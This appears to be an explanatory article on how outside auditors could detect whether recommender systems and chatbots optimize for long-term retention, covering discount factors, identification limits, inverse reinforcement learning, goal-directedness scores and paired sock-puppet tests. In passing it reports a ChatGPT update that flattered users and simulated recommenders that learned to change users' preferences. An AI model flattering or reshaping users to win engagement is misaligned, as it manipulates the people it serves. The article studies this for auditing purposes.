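# Detecting long-horizon optimization in deployed systems from the outside

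## Objectives, planning horizons and what an outsider can observe

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next on services such as YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest, and chatbots such as ChatGPT choose what to write back. The companies behind them care about retention, which is whether a user comes back within a given time, such as a day or a week. It is hard to tell from outside how far a particular system works towards that goal. The academics, journalists and regulators who audit these systems mostly lack the code, the model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the company's internal data, so they try to infer the system's objective and planning horizon from what appears on the screen. The objective is the quantity the system's choices serve to increase, such as minutes watched or return visits. The planning horizon is how far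 in the future a consequence can be and still affect the system's present choices.

A feed that shows a user a duller video than it could have may be making a mistake, or it may be giving up some engagement today to bring the user back tomorrow. Giving up engagement now can sometimes increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group of users who did not get the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, cites this case. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes a similar case at TikTok. According to internal documents revealed by Der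 Spiegel, the main feed held back some content that would have interested users, and their frustration made the app more addictive. A platform may also show duller videos because it favours "quality" content to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, as *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### A recommender as a repeated choice

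Recommenders are typically built to predict which item a user will most probably click. Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, argued that recommendation is better understood as a series of decisions, because each item shown also affects what happens afterwards. The usual formal description is a loop that starts from a state, which is what the system knows about the user. The system shows an item, and the user responds by watching, saving, hiding or leaving. The system turns that response into a number, the reward, adds the item and the response to the state, and chooses again. In RecoMind, a planning system from Pinterest, the state is a numerical summary of the user's interests plus the last several items and the user's reactions to them (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *RecoMind*).

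A system that plans picks its items to make the following sum as large as it can, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step that counts. The system multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step the reward lies in the future. With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the system chooses only by the immediate result. The survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) describes such a system as myopic.

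Suppose the lively video brings 6 minutes of watching today and 5 tomorrow, while the duller one brings 4 today and 8 tomorrow. With one step per day, the totals are 6 + 5γ and 4 + 8γ, so the duller video wins once γ exceeds two thirds. Many systems count steps in items instead of days, so even a γ close to 1 can mean a short horizon. At γ = 0.99, the hundredth item ahead counts for about 37% of the present one, and the five-hundredth for less than 1%. If someone scrolls through 500 short clips over a weekend, such a system gives almost no weight at the start of the weekend to what they will watch on Monday.

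In the same example, a myopic system whose reward is minutes watched plus a three-point bonus for informative videos would also pick the duller video, by 7 to 6. An outsider who sees only the choice cannot tell the two systems apart, and there are formal proofs about how far this ambiguity extends.

"The platform maximises watch time" can mean several things inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objective. The first is goals for a team or the whole company, such as the number of daily active users. The second is goals that a team pursues over 6 to 12 months and checks against a holdout group. The third is the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature, typically after a test of one or two weeks. The fourth is the ranking formula, with terms such as the predicted probability of a click. A company can therefore use a formula containing only predicted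 clicks to pursue a goal for next year's user numbers.

### Where long-horizon optimization can sit

Long-horizon optimization means choosing actions now for their effects many steps later. Either a model or the people who tune it can do the choosing. The optimization can come from a model's planning, from the label a model learns to predict, or from how a company chooses among versions of its product.

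RecoMind is a model that plans, with γ above 0. Ordinary recommenders are greedy. They score each item by the immediate reaction they expect and show the highest-scoring one. RecoMind instead estimates the whole discounted sum that would follow from showing an item. It learns these estimates by practising on simulated users, whose reactions come from an existing greedy model. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% over the conventional approach. But its sum stops when the user leaves the app, so later visits don't count. A γ above 0 therefore does not by itself mean a horizon of weeks.

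Retention fits the same formula in principle. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, also from Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write the ideal objective as a discounted sum in which each reward is 1 if the user returns within a set time and 0 otherwise. They explain that this objective is hard to train on directly because the signal is sparse and arrives late, and because nobody can say with confidence which of many earlier recommendations brought a user back.

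A simpler way to look ahead is to keep the model greedy and train it on a delayed label. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this on the Pinterest page that suggests related images ("pins"). The page ranked pins by a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, such as the probability that the user taps a pin, saves it or clicks through. The new model added the probability that the user saves the pin and then goes back to it, either by seeing it again the same day or by tapping on it up to six days later. In a two-month test with 24 million users, active users rose by 0.1%. The label counts only returns to the saved pin, not other returns to the app. Such a model has a horizon of about a week, even though it has no discount factor and makes each decision separately. It cannot plan a sequence in which it shows one item now because that will make a later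 one work better.

Engineers can also do the long-term planning themselves instead of leaving it to the model. Wang and colleagues searched Pinterest's records for behaviour within a visit that tends to precede lasting return. They found that saves and deep exploration of related pins predicted return, while light browsing across many topics predicted less of it after they adjusted for how much each user had seen. They then rewarded the model for the behaviour that predicted return. The evidence for that choice is correlational, as they acknowledge for part of it, and the signals predicted only moderately well. The example matters for audits because a model of this kind is trained to increase saves, even though its engineers chose saves to promote long-term return.

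A company can also produce long-horizon behavior through selection, without anyone having a theory of what brings users back. Suppose it has twenty versions of a myopic ranking model, each with different weights on likes, comments and video length. It gives each version to a random group of users (an A/B test), waits a month and keeps the version whose users returned most. If one version happens to withhold tabloid videos and this brings the most users back, that version survives, though nothing inside it represents the future. After many rounds, the surviving weights carry information about effects a month away, and the product behaves as if it planned, even though its parts are still myopic.

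*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that repeatedly training, retraining and tuning recommenders with short-term metrics "might" push them towards long-term strategies that profit the company. This is a conjecture, and the experiments behind it are small. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a game in which an agent plays against its past self, so that cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it only in the next round. An agent with γ = 0, which values only immediate reward, should never cooperate, and simple learners behaved that way. But when an outer loop periodically replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth, high rates of cooperation could appear. In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster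 and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, and selection amplified it. Neither paper measures the effect in a deployed product.

Large platforms run enough experiments to make such selection possible. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and well over 100,000 a year. All of their participants agreed that platforms put long-term outcomes first, but that waiting to observe those outcomes is infeasible. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and the company extrapolates from the results. This seems to work in most cases. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions include changes to content quality, such as the duller video. A company that judged YouTube's change at three weeks, on watch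 time alone, would have rejected it. So the effective horizon of this kind of selection depends on how long the company waits and how well it extrapolates, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

Chatbot makers select in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a handful of candidate updates to ChatGPT on users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users of one version were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone found that version too flattering, but the company released it anyway and decided within days to withdraw it. OpenAI says its A/B tests seemed to show that the users who tried it liked it. The flattery came from training that gave too much weight to whether users liked a reply, which measures their immediate reaction, and a test that included daily return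 did not stop it. One round of selection is far from a planning system, but OpenAI has continued to track return visits. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent but does check whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly".

### Why the horizon matters

A recommender can earn more reward by serving people better as they are, or by changing them into people who are easier to serve. The change itself benefits only a system that is rewarded for what users do later, which a myopic system is not.

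*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a system can show conspiracy content to Bob, who dislikes it. The first showing earns a reward of −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each further showing earns +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and positive from the third onwards, so the plan is worthwhile only for a system that looks at least three steps ahead. The paper also proves a more general result for a simplified setting in which a user can change once and never change back. If the changed user yields a higher average reward in the long run, changing the user is always the best policy when the horizon is long enough. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that simulated recommenders have learned to do this.

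Systems with short horizons can also harm users. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, so a myopic system will recommend it at every step, even as the user's trust wears away. This loss of trust is a change in the user, but it is a by-product that does not increase the system's reward. A longer horizon takes the lost trust into account and can make clickbait a bad choice, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. An auditor therefore needs more than evidence that a feed changed its users to show that it optimizes over a long horizon.

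### What the four main audit methods see

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) lists six ways to audit a platform and mentions discovering objectives under only one of them, reading the code. Outsiders rarely get access to the code, and it would not show the company's decisions about which versions to launch. Most outside work relies on four other methods.

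A sock puppet is an account that auditors run, usually with software, to imitate a user. Auditors control everything the account does, so they can give two accounts different habits and compare the resulting feeds. AlgorithmWatch notes that no run is exactly repeatable, because recommendations also depend on past activity and on other users. Sock puppets also return on a scripted schedule, so they can record that a system recommended a duller video, but not whether the video made a user more likely to come back.

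In data donation, users obtain their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, has led most online services to offer such downloads. The records cover real people's activity over long periods, including on their phones, but contain only what the company includes in the file. A viewing history, for example, does not list what the system could have shown instead.

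A panel study follows the same recruited people over time, often through a browser extension that records what they see. Researchers can link each person's feed to their reactions and survey answers. Extensions tend to miss mobile apps, where most use takes place, and they attract volunteers with an unusual interest in audits. Researchers also can't observe what the same person would have seen or done under a different recommender.

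A field experiment supplies that comparison by randomly assigning real users to different conditions on the live platform. Outsiders can usually randomise only what users control. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and found less loneliness in the fourteen-day group. This is evidence about how using assistants affects people, but it doesn't show what the assistants' makers select for. Experiments can also be too short. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that a change in social media ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users, so a two-week experiment on a feed would probably end before most of the effect on retention appeared.

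## When behaviour reveals how far ahead a system plans

Suppose a feed can show a user one of two videos. Video A brings 5 minutes of watching now and 5 at each later viewing. Video B brings 4 minutes now and 6 at each later viewing, perhaps because people who have seen it trust the app more. If the feed shows B, an auditor might conclude that the system gave up a minute now to gain more later, and might even try to work out the system's discount factor from that choice.

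With endless viewings, B costs one minute now and gains one minute every time after that, so its advantage over A is

$$-1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=-1+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This is positive when γ exceeds 0.5, so a system that counts only minutes and picks B must have a γ above 0.5. But, as with the duller video earlier, a myopic system with a bonus makes the same choice, in this case if it adds 1.5 minutes to B for "satisfaction". Watching the same choice a million times wouldn't help, since both systems make it every time. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether any amount of the data could single out one explanation.

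Economists have the same problem with people and firms. A record of choices alone does not determine how much the chooser discounts the future, so economists usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows how much an observer can learn about the discount factor from human choices by adding one assumption, and the result also applies to feeds.

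### Changing how much future is left

The auditor can learn more by varying N, the number of later viewings. Suppose the system knows N, and compare a planner that has γ = 0.6 and counts only minutes with the myopic system that adds the bonus.

| Later viewings (N) | A's total at γ = 0.6 | B's total at γ = 0.6 | Planner picks | Myopic system with bonus picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | A | B |
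| 1 | 8.00 | 7.60 | A | B |
| 2 | 9.80 | 9.76 | A | B |
| 3 | 10.88 | 11.06 | B | B |
| 4 | 11.53 | 11.83 | B | B |

The planner switches to B at N = 3, while the myopic system picks B at every N. The switch also puts γ between about 0.544 and 0.618, because preferring A at N = 2 requires γ + γ² < 1 and preferring B at N = 3 requires γ + γ² + γ³ > 1.

The range is narrow only because this planner's γ is close to 0.5. Every γ between 0.618 and 1 produces a switch at N = 2, so the auditor can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.99. To separate high values, the auditor needs a choice with a bigger sacrifice. If B lost 10 minutes now and still gained one minute at each later viewing, a system with γ = 0.9 would never pick it, because the later gains are worth at most 9 minutes in total. A system with γ = 0.99 would pick it once 11 viewings remained. Small sacrifices can show the auditor that a system looks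 ahead, but not much about whether it looks ahead by days or by months.

All of this requires an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an observed factor, here N, changes future payoffs but not the immediate payoff. Abbring and Daljord take an example from research on US drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A prescription costs the patient the same when yearly spending is $1,500 as when it is $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient is closer to paying full price. Distance from the $2,510 threshold therefore serves as N. Myopic patients cut back only once they reach the threshold, whereas forward-looking patients who are near it late in the year cut back beforehand.

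Real systems rarely switch as cleanly as the planner in the table, so an auditor mostly sees the share of the time each option is shown. In the model that Abbring and Daljord use, random noise affects every choice, so the system chooses the better option more often, but not always. The log odds of B (the natural logarithm of B's share divided by A's) then equal B's value minus A's, measured here in minutes. At the last viewing, N = 0, B is worth one minute less than A, so the log odds are −1 and the planner shows B 27% of the time. With one viewing left, the difference is −0.4 and B's share is 40%. The increase in the log odds, 0.6, equals γ.

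If the planner also has the satisfaction bonus, its shares of B become 62% and 75%, but its log odds still rise by 0.6, from 0.5 to 1.1. The bonus cancels out because it is part of the immediate payoff, which is the same in both situations, so the auditor doesn't need to know its size or even that it exists. A myopic system with the bonus shows B 62% of the time at both values of N, so its log odds don't rise.

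To estimate γ, the auditor needs to know what B gains later and how noisy the choices are. A rise of 0.6 could come from γ = 0.6 and a later gain of one minute, or from γ = 0.3 and a later gain of two. It is therefore easier to show that γ is above zero than to estimate its value. Economists can often do better, because they observe how each choice changes a person's situation and can use the person's later choices to estimate how good each situation is. An auditor of a feed has much less of this information.

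### Why several discount factors can fit

Abbring and Daljord prove that a valid exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, once values very close to 1 are left out, and that this set can contain more than one value. Many applied economists have assumed that the restriction yields a single value.

A third video shows how this happens. Video C is a cliffhanger with a disappointing sequel. It brings 4 minutes now, 8.25 at the next viewing and 2.5 at the one after. Compared with A, it loses 1 minute, then gains 3.25, then loses 2.5. Suppose the system shows C instead of A 27% of the time at the last viewing and 50% of the time when two viewings remain. The log odds have risen from −1 to 0, so the discounted future effects of C must add up to 1:

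$$3.25\gamma-2.5\gamma^2=1$$

Both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 solve this equation. The higher γ puts more weight on both the gain at the next viewing and the loss after that, and the two effects cancel. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. A system with the lower value hardly looks beyond the next two or three steps, while one with the higher value looks dozens of steps ahead.

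When the number of steps is limited, as it is here, the equation has at most as many solutions as there are steps left after the earlier of the two choices. It has only one if every later effect favours the same option, as with A and B, where each extra viewing favours B. That condition is hard to guarantee for a feed, where clickbait, for example, may bring a user back tomorrow but put them off next month.

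A further comparison can rule out the wrong answer. With one viewing left, a system with γ = 0.5 would show C 65% of the time, and one with γ = 0.8 would show it 83% of the time. But this requires precise data. Abbring and Daljord give an example with a true discount factor of 0.90 and two comparisons. The first also fits a value of 0.17 and the second a value of 0.07, so only 0.90 fits both. They then changed the choice shares by too little to show at two decimal places. After that, no value fitted both comparisons exactly, and values from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91 fitted reasonably well. An auditor who estimates shares from a few hundred bot sessions will make larger errors, of several percentage points.

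A false exclusion restriction is a worse problem, because it can go unnoticed. Sometimes the auditor can detect it from the data. If B's share rose from 27% at N = 0 to 40% at N = 1 and then to 70% at N = 2, the log odds would have risen by about 1.25 in the last step. That increase should equal γ², which cannot be more than 1, so the auditor would know that something was wrong. In other cases, some discount factor fits the data perfectly well under the false assumption, so the auditor cannot use the data to test the assumption and has to defend it on other grounds.

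### Recovering the objective as well

Auditors usually want to know the system's objective too. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that mostly choose the best option but leave something to chance. They proved that for any such pattern of behaviour, and any discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1, many different rewards make the behaviour optimal.

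An observer who sees an agent in only one environment can always reinterpret its concern for the future as a taste for something in the present, because its behaviour there doesn't provide enough information to determine its rewards. With 10 situations and 3 options in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The shares of the time the agent picks each option supply only 20 independent numbers, since the three shares in each situation must add up to 100%. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each situation, which correspond to how much the agent values being in that situation.

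The result covers γ = 0, so for any planner, some one-step reward produces the same choices. A myopic system will match the planner with γ = 0.6 at every N if B earns an immediate bonus of 0.6 minutes when one viewing remains, 0.96 when two remain and 1.176 when three remain. The exclusion restriction rules out this bonus because it grows with N. Without that restriction, the table above could not distinguish a planner from a myopic system. Cao and colleagues also point out that many popular methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a myopic agent. If an auditor applied one to a feed that plans, the estimated reward would already include the value of future rewards.

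The same paper has a more hopeful theorem. An observer can recover the reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, by watching two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or by watching behaviour under the same reward in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. But the observer has to know the discount factors, which are what an auditor is trying to find out.

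*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) dropped that requirement. The researchers simulated experts that shared a reward but had different, unknown discount factors, in three small test worlds, including one where the expert chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. They tested discount factors in steps of 0.01, checking whether any single reward could explain all the experts. With three experts, only the true discount factors worked. With two experts in the simplest world, every pair of discount factors they tried worked, each with its own reward, and about 40% of those rewards gave poor results on new tasks. An extra expert helps because it adds more equations than unknowns.

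These experiments used exact knowledge of how each expert behaves. When Yao and colleagues ran a practical learning algorithm, the discount factors it found were inaccurate but in the right order. That might be enough for an audit, where it would be useful to know that one version of a feed looks further ahead than another, even without a figure for either. But the comparison assumes a shared reward. Two platforms, or two versions of one platform's feed, may well weight likes and comments differently, and a difference in behaviour could then come entirely from those weights rather than from the horizon.

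### When the future fades in a different way

The discussion so far has assumed that each step into the future shrinks a reward by the same factor, but a company can build its system differently. If engineers train a model on whether a user returns within seven days, a return on the sixth day counts in full, while a first return on the eighth doesn't count at all. People seem to discount steeply at first and then more slowly, and engineers who tune a product by hand may do the same.

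*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human behaviour, gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). It can lead an agent to change its mind merely because time has passed. In the paper's example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent doesn't exercise.

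Their main result is that an observer who knows exactly how such an agent behaves, from unlimited data, still cannot work out its reward well enough to predict what an agent with the same reward but a different way of discounting would do. In nearly all environments, this is true whenever the two agents give different weight to the next step. So an auditor who recovered a reward from a company's current feed could not use it to predict what would happen if the company lengthened the feed's horizon.

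In the A and B example, an auditor who assumes the wrong discount curve could badly misjudge the horizon. An exponential system with γ = 0.6 switches to B at N = 3. A hyperbolic system with k = 1 does too, because 1/2 + 1/3 is less than 1 and adding 1/4 takes the sum over 1. Yet the exponential system gives the tenth later viewing a weight of 0.6%, while the hyperbolic system gives it 9%. A system that halves the weight of all future viewings and then multiplies by 0.95 at each step also switches at N = 3, but gives the tenth viewing a weight of 30%.

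That last pattern is called present bias, and measuring it requires estimating two numbers, the one-off cut (here 0.5) and the ordinary discount factor (0.95). Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) found in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, in theory, exclusion restrictions usually narrow the two numbers to a finite set of pairs. In practice, researchers can estimate their product precisely but not each number separately. The product is the weight on the next step. The ordinary discount factor determines how far ahead the chooser looks after that, so it matters most for a horizon of weeks, but it is hard to measure. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for changes of mind, as in the gym example, or for a willingness to restrict one's own future options.

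### Predicting a system and scoring its goals

Instead of trying to recover γ, an auditor could try to predict what the system will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can predict under generous assumptions. It assumes that the observer sees every decision, its consequences and the utility (the payoff the system tries to maximise). It also assumes that the system does maximise this utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in its training environment.

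Even so, the observer can fail to predict what a system will choose. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The observer tries to predict its choice for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that fit all the observed data equally well. The first treatment is best under one model, and the second is best under the other. With more favourable data the observer could rule out one treatment, and watching the system in several environments helps. But if the system learns only that something about the environment has changed, and not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

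If the observer cannot see the utility and can assume nothing about how it relates to what they do see, past behaviour again puts no limit on what the system might do in new conditions. Someone auditing a feed is close to this position, since they see watch time and likes, at least for their own accounts, but have to guess how the system's reward relates to them. The result also matters for tests with unusual accounts, because when a bot visits on a schedule that few real users follow, the feed's response depends on what its model has inferred about such users, which may have little to do with its horizon.

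*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how strongly a system pursues a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, allowing for imperfect competence. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

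Suppose the planner with γ = 0.6 faces each N from 0 to 5 equally often. It picks A at three of these values and B at the other three. The goal "minutes now" gives the same prediction at every N, so it does no better than chance and scores 0. The goal "discounted total minutes" predicts every choice and scores 0.69, but the goal "immediate reward, with a bonus for B that grows with N" does too. MEG compares only goals that the auditor has thought of, and it gives the same score to any two that predict the same behaviour.

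MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer might suspect a recommender of trying to influence users' preferences without knowing in which direction. MEG can handle this by taking the highest score over a family of goals. They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. An auditor can therefore find signs of a goal about next week without waiting a week, but a system whose goals concern only tomorrow will show the same signs.

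The score is also hard to compute in practice, because a researcher has to run different policies in the environment, and outsiders can't run a different recommender on a platform's users. The experiments so far used a grid of 40 squares. In one of them, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the agent's target area, and the agent's score for that goal fell because more policies now reached the target without aiming at it. Similarly, if most reasonable feeds bring people back, a high return rate is weak evidence that a feed aims to bring them back.

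*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. One objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese, and one could also ask whether a feed that aims to bring users back within a day has the same goal as one that aims to bring them back within a month. Another objection is that MEG treats the agent as the only one in its world. When two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Feeds have the same problem, because creators change their videos to suit the ranking and users learn to steer it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

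MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may mean only that the researcher left out the variable that mattered. The objection is strong against anyone who wants to certify that a feed "is 0.4 goal-directed", but it has less force against an auditor who specifies two explanations in advance, such as "minutes now" and "minutes over the next month", and looks for a situation in which they predict different choices. The auditor doesn't have to settle whether the longer goal is the system's "real" goal.

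### A test with paired accounts

To try this on a real feed, an auditor needs a stand-in for N that the platform can observe. On a paid service, a cancelled subscription with a known end date would be a fairly clean one. On a free feed, the auditor would have to use visiting habits. One account might return every evening for two months, while its paired account visits for a few evenings and then stays away for weeks.

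The auditor would set up many such pairs of sock puppets. The two accounts in a pair have the same location, language and type of device, and have watched the same videos for the same number of seconds. For the test, they open the app at the same moment, before the effect of either viewing history has had time to fade. The auditor then compares how many B-type videos each account receives. These are videos that earlier evidence links to less watching now and more return later. The test also needs pairs in which both accounts have the same habits, because even their feeds will differ somewhat. Only a gap larger than theirs counts as a result.

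The auditor cannot be sure of the gap's direction in advance. N is fixed in the worked example, but on a real platform what the user sees partly determines whether they return. Suppose B raises the chance of return from 50% to 60% for a wavering user and from 98% to 99% for a habitual one, and each return adds 20 minutes of viewing. B's later gain is then 2 minutes for the wavering user and 0.2 for the habitual one. If showing B reduces current viewing by a minute, a system that aims at retention will show it only to the wavering user, although that user has fewer viewings ahead. A system that mainly builds up the viewing time of loyal users would do the reverse. Because both systems are looking ahead, the auditor has to accept a gap in either direction, which makes it easier to mistake an irrelevant difference for evidence of planning.

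The most serious of these irrelevant differences is that return habits also predict immediate responses. People who open an app every evening may have more patience with slow videos than people who open it twice a month. Suppose a myopic system has learned that everyone watches A for 5 minutes, while habitual users watch B for 5.2 minutes and others watch it for 4. It will show B to the habitual account and A to its partner, as a planner might. Making the two bots behave identically does not solve this, because the system learned its predictions from millions of real users and will treat a bot with a daily habit like the real people who have one. The exclusion restriction fails because of how the system learned, which the auditor cannot see or control.

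Using several stand-ins for N would help. A cancelled subscription, a free trial about to end and an irregular habit all suggest a shorter future, but each probably goes with different tastes. If the gap were about the same size with all of them, differences in taste would be a less likely explanation. If the results contradicted each other, at least one of the exclusion restrictions would be false.

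The auditor also doesn't see the immediate reward. The auditor can see how long the bots watch, but the system chooses using its own predictions of watch time, likes, shares and whatever else the company includes. If these terms are the same for both accounts, they cancel, as the satisfaction bonus did, but the auditor cannot check that they are the same. Nor can the auditor convert a gap in shares into a value of γ without knowing how much later reward the system predicts and how much randomness the feed contains. At most, this test could provide evidence that γ is above zero, or that something else has the same effect.

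A one-step model of retention would also pass the test. Such a model works like Pinterest's model of returns to saved pins, but predicts whether the user comes back to the app. It would show B wherever B makes a return more likely, as a planner would. That is a problem only if the auditor wants to know whether the model itself plans, since the feed as a whole selects videos for their later effects in both cases.

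Changing the environment might distinguish a planner from a one-step model. A planner may show the first episode of a series because the second will bring the user back. If the bot blocks the channel before the second episode appears, the planner no longer has that reason to show other first episodes by the same makers, and it should stop at once if it takes the block into account. A one-step model that learned from users who hadn't blocked anything might keep recommending them until the company retrained it. But a one-step model that receives the block as an input could stop just as quickly, so this test too depends on a guess about what the system knows.

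A test that finds no gap is also hard to interpret. The system may be myopic, it may have predicted the same future for both accounts, or the available videos may have had no lasting effects. Abbring and Daljord describe firms that can enter and leave a market at no cost. These firms do best by maximising this period's profit, however much they care about the future, so their discount factor can't be inferred from their choices. Similarly, if nothing the feed shows today changes what the user does next month, a system that plans a year ahead will behave exactly like one that doesn't plan ahead.

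## Systems known to optimize for the long term, and the traces they leave

Engineers at several companies have published papers describing the rewards and horizons of recommenders they tested on live users. Apart from leaks such as the one from TikTok, these papers are the best public evidence of how a long horizon changes a feed, and so of what an auditor would have to detect.

An early example is the recommender that YouTube engineers described in 2019. They trained it with REINFORCE, which makes a recommendation more probable the more reward followed it. Each video is credited with its own reward plus the discounted rewards from later recommendations. Suppose one video earned a reward of 2 and the next two earned 5 and 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first video's credit would be 2 + 4.5 + 3.24 = 9.74. A video that earned 6 just before the user left would get only 6.

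*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system learns from records of what an older system recommended. Engineers correct for this by giving more weight to the recorded recommendations that the new system would be more likely to make. The 2019 method used one such weight per recommendation and left out the weights for later steps, so the future rewards it learned from still depended on the older system's later choices. Matveev and colleagues keep several of these weights in their own music recommender, which they tested on recorded data. The recommender's reward is 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of a track the user plays. It uses γ = 0.9 and a horizon of one listening session.

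They also point out that reinforcement learning, which includes REINFORCE, doesn't always optimize over a long horizon. Two deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to align their recommendations with an existing ranking model, not to increase long-term reward. An auditor who learns that a feed uses reinforcement learning therefore still doesn't know how far ahead it optimizes.

### Four recent deployments

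Four more recent systems have gone through large live tests. Pinterest's planning system, RecoMind, looks ahead within a single visit. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that estimates the long-run value of the relationship between a user and a creator. Spotify ranks podcasts by how much people will listen to them over two months, using a method from *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025). The fourth system is the Pinterest model of returns to saved pins by Jiang and colleagues.

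| System | Reward | Horizon | Live test | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | Predicted probability that the user saves a video | One visit, γ = 0.75 per video | 40 million users | Watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81%; saves +3.69% |
| Kuaishou (Li and colleagues) | Watch time over a user's successive encounters with one creator | γ = 0.9 per encounter | 20% of users, November to December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |
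| Spotify (Zhang and colleagues) | Days on which the user listens to a newly found podcast | 60 days | Hundreds of millions of users, two months | Listening days per recommendation shown +7% |
| Pinterest (Jiang and colleagues) | Whether the user saves a pin and goes back to it | Up to six days after the save | About 12 million users per group, two months | Active users +0.1% |

The two discount factors imply very different horizons, although their values look similar. In RecoMind, a step is one video, and the tenth video ahead counts for less than 6% as much as the present one. At Kuaishou, a step is one encounter between a user and a creator, and the tenth encounter ahead counts for 35% as much as the present one. If the user comes across that creator twice a week, the tenth encounter is five weeks away.

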